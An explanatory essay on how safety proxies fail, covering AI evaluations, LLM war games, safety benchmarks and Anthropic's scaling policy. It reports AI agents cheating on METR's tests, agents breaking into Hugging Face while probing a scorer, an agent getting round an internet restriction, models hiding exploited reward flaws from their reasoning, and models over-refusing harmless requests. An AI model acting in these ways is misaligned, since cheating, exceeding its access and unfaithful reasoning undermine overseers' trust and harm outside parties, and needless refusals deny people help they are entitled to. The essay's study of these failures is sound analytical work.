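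In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. On its standard agent set-up, METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and by that rule the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

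A model's honest ability presumably lies between the two figures. Suppose it solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 25. Its success rate is 45 per cent if the tester counts cheats as failures, and 75 per cent if the tester counts them as successes. Without the loopholes, it would presumably have solved some of the 30 properly. The time horizon is defined by a 50 per cent success rate, which falls between these two results, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimated horizon from hours to weeks.

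This is the mild outcome, in which a proxy stops being informative, but it gets worse if someone relies on the number. A developer who takes the low figure at face value may give the model more freedom than it should have, and the high figure could cause needless alarm.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models did direct harm when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, this is the adversarial kind of failure that Gao and colleagues had left out because their models were too weak for it. The score didn't account for harm to outside companies, so the agents could pursue a high score while harming one.

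METR based its judgement of what the agents were trying to do partly on what they wrote while they worked. Whether such writing is reliable matters even more in experiments where a model writes that it is acting for the sake of peace.

### Language models in simulated wars

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which one language model controlled eight imaginary nations. Over 14 turns, each nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from disarmament and trade deals to invasion and nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that the actions would have real consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, and others after an invasion or a cyberattack. Each model played every scenario ten times.

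To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score that roughly doubled with every step in severity. A peaceful gesture scored −2, a violent act short of nuclear war 28, and a nuclear strike 60. The total is a proxy with a blind spot of its own, since a nation could offset one nuclear strike with thirty peaceful gestures. Looking at the violent actions separately avoids this problem. These were their shares of all actions in the scenario that began peacefully:

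| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |

All of these models are now long out of date. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, was never typical.

None of the models significantly reduced tensions during a game. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the peaceful scenario, though most of the other models' increases could have been due to chance. Every model built up its armed forces, even though disarmament was an available action and brought benefits. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models equated more weapons with more security, the mistake at the centre of the security dilemma.

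In one game, GPT-4-Base ordered a full nuclear attack and gave as its reasoning, "I just want to have peace in the world." Rivera and colleagues warn that the stated reason probably doesn't explain the choice, even though the attack looks like a clear case of a policy destroying the goal it cites. Other transcripts from the same model support their warning. Before one set of peaceful moves it copied out the opening of *Star Wars*, and before a military build-up it wrote "blahblah blahblah blah". The sentence about peace deserves no more weight as an explanation than those passages do.

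The more ordinary transcripts are also more worrying. In one, GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, justified a nuclear attack on another nation, Purple, as a way to remove Purple's nuclear threat, which resembles an argument a human strategist might make.

The design may have encouraged some of the violence. The nations had conflicting aims, and some wanted to change the world order. When Rivera and colleagues removed these aims from the prompts, GPT-3.5 chose significantly fewer severe actions. They also suggest that the models learned from literature on international relations that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, but did not test this.

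### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

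The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four levels of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs careful reading because GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. The game included random accidents that replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and twice an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice of a lesser nuclear option into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

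No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The opponent stepped down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear action, and only 18 per cent of the time after actual nuclear use.

Restraint also did badly in these games, so they don't show that force always defeats itself. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, its opponents learned that they could safely push it, and it lost every game. In Jervis's deterrence model, an ambitious rival treats a restrained one this way. In the same setting, Claude escalated further and won all of its games. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated much more and won six games out of eight.

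Winning this game is itself a proxy. A leader won by a knockout or by finishing ahead in the final balance between the two states, even after using nuclear weapons. A government that wanted its people to live in peace would have used different criteria, and might have counted most of these victories as disasters.

Payne's results show what these models can do, but they are weaker evidence of what the models would do in office. He ran only 21 games. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Some scenarios also made backing down risky by design, for instance by warning that allies might defect. The tournament had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated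 crisis between the United States and China, but that study used older models and a different game.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites Payne, covers how models handle proliferation and arms control as well as crises that have already begun.

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues trained a model to increase a proxy for peace, so their games do not test Goodhart's law. The models' behaviour is more like the misjudgement of the planners in Vietnam, who expected force to bring security and used more force when it failed.

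### When a refusal counts as safety

Developers use a direct proxy for safety when they measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The measure is useful because a model that explains how to make a nerve agent is unsafe. But a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, including requests from people trying to protect someone, such as a parent asking which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed or a nurse asking what an overdose looks like.

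Imagine that a chatbot receives 1,000 dangerous requests and 10,000 protective ones. The old version refuses 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and 2 per cent of the protective ones. The new version refuses 99 per cent and 20 per cent. Then:

extra dangerous requests refused = 1,000 × (0.99 − 0.90) = 90

extra protective requests refused = 10,000 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 1,800

The new version looks safer on a test made up only of dangerous requests. It is safer overall only if answering a dangerous request does, on average, more than 20 times as much harm as refusing a protective one. That may well be true of requests about nerve agents, but it is much less likely for questions whose answers are printed on a product's label.

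Researchers can test for the second kind of error by giving models harmless requests that sound alarming. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which contains 250 such requests, including a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The chat version of Llama 2 refused more than a third outright. These 2023 results don't show how often today's models make the same mistake.

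Llama 2 Chat was among the most cautious models when answering questions, but among the most violent when running a country in the war games. Refusing requests that contain alarming words and avoiding harmful actions are evidently different skills, so a model that scores well on one may not score well on the other.

This is not an argument against safety training. GPT-4 launched no nuclear strikes in any of the three scenarios, while nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training. The training may have helped partly by making the model follow the game properly, and GPT-4-Base also saw less of each game's history. But the gap is large, and it suggests that optimising an imperfect proxy for good behaviour did a lot of good before it did any harm.

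### Does a stated reason explain the act?

A private memorandum can reveal a politician's motives because its author didn't write it for the public. The chain of thought that many language models now write before they answer looks like the same kind of evidence. In both sets of war games, the other players couldn't see it.

The evidence that a model's written reasoning reflects the real causes of its behaviour is mixed at best. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chen's team also trained models in settings where the reward had a flaw. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost always, but in most of these settings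 their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Asking a model about its attitudes is no safer, because its answers may not predict how learning to cheat will affect it. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to teach a model that reward hacking is acceptable before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed the practice favourably. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat, its behaviour elsewhere became worse than that of models that had never seen the documents, although a simple statement of permission in the prompt had prevented this.

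Payne gives more weight to the reasoning in his games, with some justification. The models based their predictions on what their opponents had done, and their assessments often matched the play. Claude repeatedly described a strategy of going further than it had announced, and did so. Text that matches behaviour over many turns is stronger evidence than one sentence about peace, but it doesn't establish that the stated reasoning caused the behaviour. In one game, Claude also wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and it escalated dramatically on the same turn.

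Researchers could test whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision by editing the reasoning and leaving everything else alone. For example, they could replace an argument for striking first with an argument for waiting. If the model still launched the strike, the original argument probably didn't cause it. Without such a test, researchers can't tell from a transcript that cites peace whether a wish for peace led to the attack or the model just produced the usual justification for one.

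METR's interpretation of the Hugging Face incident is reasonably strong but not certain. Investigators could compare what the agents wrote with what hundreds of them did, which is better than relying on either alone.

### Where the comparison holds

Training is where AI systems most resemble human institutions. Reward models leave things out, as a count of tails did, and optimisation exploits the omissions. More optimisation improves results at first and later worsens them, a pattern that Gao and colleagues could fit with two-parameter curves. A system can also reach a high score in several ways, some of which bypass the goal. None of this requires the agent to intend anything, as John and colleagues already allowed when they counted peahens as regulators.

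Intent matters more for deciding what to call the failure. A Colombian soldier who dressed a dead farm worker as a guerrilla knew what the army wanted and that he was faking it. The robot hand's behavior can be explained without any such knowledge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case because they worked out a plan over many steps, but an agent can make a plan aimed at a scorer without understanding that the scorer stands for something people care about.

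Residents of Hanoi knew that the city paid for rat tails, and could stop farming rats when the payments ended. A trained AI model, by contrast, keeps the habits it learned in training even when it no longer receives rewards, and these habits may not even match what was rewarded. Maier and colleagues mention image-recognition systems that learned to identify insects partly by the leaves behind them. The developers had rewarded correct answers, and the leaves were a good clue in the training pictures. So even a perfect reward could produce a system that pursues something else.

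Punishment also works differently. The tribunal in Colombia can sentence a colonel, which may deter others. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but it makes little sense to hold the model responsible. The people who chose the score and decided how strongly to optimize the model for it are responsible, as were the generals who ranked their brigades by kills.

AI systems are easier to experiment on than armies. Jose and Stastny could train the same model several times, changing only the prompt or the loopholes, and compare the results. Dell and Querubin couldn't vary military strategy themselves, so they relied on differences created by rounding.

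## How do AI developers and governments use the word "safety"?

AI models are easy to test, so a developer who calls a new model safer than the last can usually support the claim with a score. The meaning of that score depends on the kind of safety it measures. Deepak P. (2024) distinguishes several meanings of "safety" in *AI Safety*, a critique of how governments and companies took up the term in late 2023. It can mean that software works as intended, that it withstands hackers, or that it respects widely shared values, for instance by not rejecting job applicants because of their race.

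Because "safety" has so many meanings, a developer has some choice about which improvement to advertise. *Safetywashing* means presenting work as progress in safety when it doesn't make anything safer. It resembles putting "safety" in the title of an unrelated bill, except that the person making the claim can often cite a number to support it.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers were using to measure safety. They suspected that many of these mainly measured a model's general capability. If so, a company could raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model.

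They first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the results on the same scale. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave them the weights that spread the models out as far as possible:

capabilities score = weight₁ × result on test 1 + … + weight₁₂ × result on test 12

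This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the order is the same, and −100 per cent means that it is reversed. Where necessary they flipped a benchmark so that a higher score always meant a safer model. These are some of the results:

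| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
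| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could probably have raised its TruthfulQA score by training with more computing power.

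The more capable models more often told users what they wanted to hear, and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A company that published only its results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA could have reported steady progress in safety while those risks grew.

Sometimes the choice of formula decides what a test measures. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

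Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose model A is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Model B is right 90 per cent of the time but gives every answer 100 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. B gets the better (lower) score even though it is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated. In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based on calibration error alone.

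### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues use a stricter standard than the definition of safetywashing above. For them, a technique counts as safety research only if it improves a model's safety disproportionately more than its other properties. A method that halved a model's dangerous mistakes might fail this standard if it also made the model better at everything else.

The reasoning behind the standard is that larger models will make fewer of those mistakes anyway, so safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that will persist or get worse. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 65, and other models of similar capability average 79. The company can credit its safety work with about one point of the 15-point improvement.

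But users still get all 15 points. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses protects patients, whether or not it also writes better code. A high correlation therefore shows only that the developer may have done nothing special to achieve a safety property, not that the property is worthless.

Labelling ordinary research "safety" doesn't show bad faith. Ren and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Readers may assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety, researchers have a reason to describe their work in terms that appeal to funders, and companies under public pressure want to look responsible. All of these people may believe the label. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety result, but they describe this as a mistake rather than a deception. That part had a 76.8 per cent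 correlation with capabilities, and BBQ's creators had included it only as a point of comparison.

A low correlation with capabilities does not guarantee that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they go further than their evidence when they conclude that *alignment theory*, which reasons from large-scale risks down to research problems, is a counterproductive guide to safety work. They show that popular alignment tests mostly measured how capable the models were. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but the problems the theorists described might still exist even if no one has measured them.

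### What later studies found

The models in that study are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues tested newer ones in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Their results partly confirm the earlier ones. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

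Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and the two tendencies were clearly distinct. This supports testing for both kinds of error.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. In a comparison that covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, benchmarks that scored answers the same way were more likely to agree than benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may have many sides. But a company that can choose between several tests of the same concept can probably find one that its model does well on.

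On bias, the two studies differ somewhat. Ren and colleagues found that most of the bias tests they examined were not closely tied to capability. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score behaves more like a test of reasoning than like other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Ren and colleagues scored BBQ's ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately, which may explain the difference. The accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

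All such correlations depend on the choice of models and metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and three other independent researchers examined tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each one is safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. Another metric measures how many of the harmless records a model correctly judges safe. Its correlation with general knowledge fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the sample grew from nine models to twenty. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, several from the same families, so their individual figures may be unstable even if the overall pattern holds.

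Some risks also appear to grow with capability. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several groups report preliminary evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is that a more capable model can help with more harmful tasks. GPT-5 might be able to help design a weapon, which GPT-2 was far from being able to do. A developer's models can therefore improve on most published safety tests while the total harm they could do increases.

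### Building AI in order to make it safe

Some developers agree that more capable AI is more dangerous, but say they build it partly for the sake of safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out this argument in two essays. The first, from September, is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The second, from November, is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The argument needs four premises:

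1. Many organisations can build powerful AI, including authoritarian governments, so it will arrive even if a careful company stays out.
2. The danger depends on how developers build it, and careful ones can make the risks very small.
3. A successful and careful company can make its rivals more careful too.
4. These benefits outweigh any harm the company does by speeding up the field.

Amodei calls the third premise the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Overall, he claims that Anthropic can make the risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. This is the right comparison for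 judging whether the strategy defeats its own goal.

The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practice. In thezvi's view, even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, so bringing rivals up to that level does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without leading, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

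The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, since a dozen companies now have safety frameworks for advanced models, and presumably all of them hope to build some. This shows that someone else would build powerful AI, but not that they would have done so as soon. The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic has kept its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse running since May 2025. But Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

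The third premise has the most visible support. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. California, New York and the European Union later passed rules that drew on such frameworks. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, and a written framework is only a proxy for careful work. Still, events happened in the order we would expect if Amodei's account were right.

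The fourth premise is the hardest to test, but a sum with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose that without the careful company, powerful AI would arrive with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The company's good example reduces the risk to 8 per cent, but its success also makes the technology arrive two years earlier. Then:

break-even value of a year = (10 − 8) / 2 = 1 percentage point

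If each lost year of preparation adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, the total is 11 per cent, and the company has made the world more dangerous by its own standard. If each lost year adds only half a point, the total is 9 per cent, and the company has helped.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. That is a strong argument for slowing down now, but it also makes any speeding up that Anthropic has already caused more harmful. To defend the company's record, he would have to argue that it brought those models forward very little, or that its influence on other developers was worth more than the lost time. Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the charge that its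 strategy defeats itself and the defence against that charge are both plausible but unproven.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic also used to answer the charge that it was racing by saying it would stop if it couldn't go on safely. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

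In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had exceptions from the start. The first version allowed one in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The second exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this belief.

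Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so it couldn't count on rules that would bind everyone.
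- The safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund describe another reason, which closely fits Goodhart's law. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself declared whether a model had crossed a threshold, and declaring that it had could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it, which may have put pressure on the measurement that was supposed to trigger the pledge.

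Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals, called a roadmap, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger measures, such as protecting its models from theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, expected some people to be upset. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

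Critics can check Anthropic's new promises more often than the old one, but they have to rely largely on what the company tells them. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. One goal was to find ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its "bug bounty" programme together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This sounds like real progress, and Anthropic had set the goal and the method of assessment in advance, but it also wrote the report that determined whether the goal had been met.

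Williams and Freund worry that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to promise less. They still came to see the new version more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and thought an honest policy better than a promise it wouldn't keep. The claim that the change defeated its purpose is so far only a prediction. To show it, a critic would have to identify a model that Anthropic would have held back under the old policy, and harm that followed from its release.

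### Pauses without a pledge

Later in 2026, two companies paused some of their work although no such pledge required it. OpenAI did so first, after agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it suspended more, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

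In his September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same that day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

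On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did pause in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped general releases of new advanced models, and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks to move staff to safety work and strengthen security. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in AI research.

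| Measure | What outsiders can see | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports | The documents, with some passages removed | Mostly Anthropic, with a yearly outside review of procedure and outside review of some reports |
| OpenAI's pauses | Whether a model comes out, but not whether training has stopped | OpenAI decides when it is safe to resume |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may publish | The evaluators, as long as the company gives them access |
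| The White House accord | Whether each company sets up the controls it promised | An outside auditor, but no court can enforce the accord |
| Anthropic's pause in November | Whether new models come out | Anthropic, and perhaps its embedded evaluators |

These pauses are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, because an insincere company would be less willing to accept such delays. Amodei calls them costly, and he announced them eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors were watching closely. An insincere company might still pause if customers and regulators valued a reputation for safety more than six weeks of training. Anthropic had also kept releasing new models in the preceding months, and without a pledge it can end the pause at any time.

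None of this shows whether the measures made AI safer. A pause could backfire if a less careful rival used the time to take the lead, or achieve nothing if the company caught up afterwards by working faster. Judging the effect would require knowing what researchers did with the extra weeks and whether they found problems they would otherwise have missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the pace of development in January 2027, but this too is only a promise so far.

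### Whose safety?

Some critics object to what the word "safety" leaves out. Deepak P. gives the example of a program that rejects a job application for reasons linked to the applicant's race or sex. The program works as its owner intended, and nobody has hacked it. The applicant can't complain, because the program doesn't explain its decisions. If "safe" means that nothing visibly goes wrong, this program is safe, and a company can use the label to protect a harmful product. Developers may prefer to keep their systems opaque, because openness would expose them to criticism.

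He also argues that the word has already changed European law. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act referred mostly to the safety of people, whereas a press release about the December 2023 agreement referred to making AI safe. This is weak evidence, because the same sentence also includes a commitment to respect fundamental rights. Research on benchmarks provides better support for his broader complaint. If the only bias result a company publishes mainly measures reasoning, its model can look fairer just because it reasons better, while the rejected applicant is no better off.

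Other critics suspect that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. Amodei says people have accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which means bending rules to suit the industry they govern, because it supports regulation. The worry is reasonable because complying costs a small company as much as a large one. If audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $20 million would pay all of it. Even if such rules did nothing for safety, they could leave the market to a few large companies.

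But a company that was sincerely worried would also ask for regulation. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for asking for too little, arguing that if it believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for strong rules. The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motives than its support alone. Rules that exempt small developers would do little to keep them out of the market. Support for a limit on the pace of the most advanced work is harder to interpret, because the limit would restrict the leading companies most but could also stop rivals from overtaking them.

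Commercial motives don't settle the matter either, because a sincere company would also need investors. Quartz fairly described an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement", and Outlook India pointed out that AI companies were calling for a slower pace while raising money to build more. Hirschman's objection applies to critics who go further and say that safety efforts are making AI more dangerous. They need evidence of what would have happened without those efforts.

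### National security as an argument for speed and for limits

Governments and companies also appeal to national security to support opposite policies. Some argue that the United States shouldn't slow AI development because China would take the lead. Amodei partly agrees. He wants democracies to stay ahead, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China so that democracies can slow down without losing their lead. In terms of the security dilemma, he treats China mainly as an ambitious rival, but still wants to negotiate with it as one might with a frightened rival.

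The same fear can justify tighter limits. A model that can find weaknesses in computer systems endangers the country that built it if it escapes control or someone steals it. The risk of theft especially weakens the case for speed, because an American company that trains the world's most powerful model gives its country an advantage only while nobody else has a copy. If RAND is right that companies can't yet stop the most capable state hackers, a rival state may steal and use the model that an American company hurried to build.

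Suppose racing gives a country a one-year lead, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival steals the model as soon as it is finished. The expected lead is then only six months, and in half the cases the rival gets a model it might have needed another year to build. Whether the race still makes the country safer depends on how much the lead is worth and how much harm the stolen model could do. These numbers are invented, and real thefts may be less likely or easier to detect.

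Securitization makes it harder to have this argument in public, because a government that treats AI as a matter of survival can keep the relevant facts secret. Voters may hear that a faster programme is necessary for national security without learning how well the companies protect their models. RAND expects the strongest protection to require help from national security agencies. A government that wants its companies to move faster for security's sake therefore has a good reason to help them protect their models first.

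## What keeps a policy tied to its goal?

In many of the cases so far, the people judged by a measure also produced it. Colombian units reported their own kills, and Anthropic wrote the report that determined whether it had met its own safety goal. The obvious remedy is to have someone else do the measuring, as many industries already do with outside auditors. But an auditor often depends on the firm it audits for its next contract.

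### Auditors who don't depend on the client

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing this relationship makes auditors more honest, and whether honest audits reduce pollution. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price factories paid, auditors probably skipped some measurements.

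The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half of them stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent independent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
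- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the repeat readings put 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. An invented reading in that range would pass without attracting attention.

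Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of all readings to about 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the state regulator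 saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

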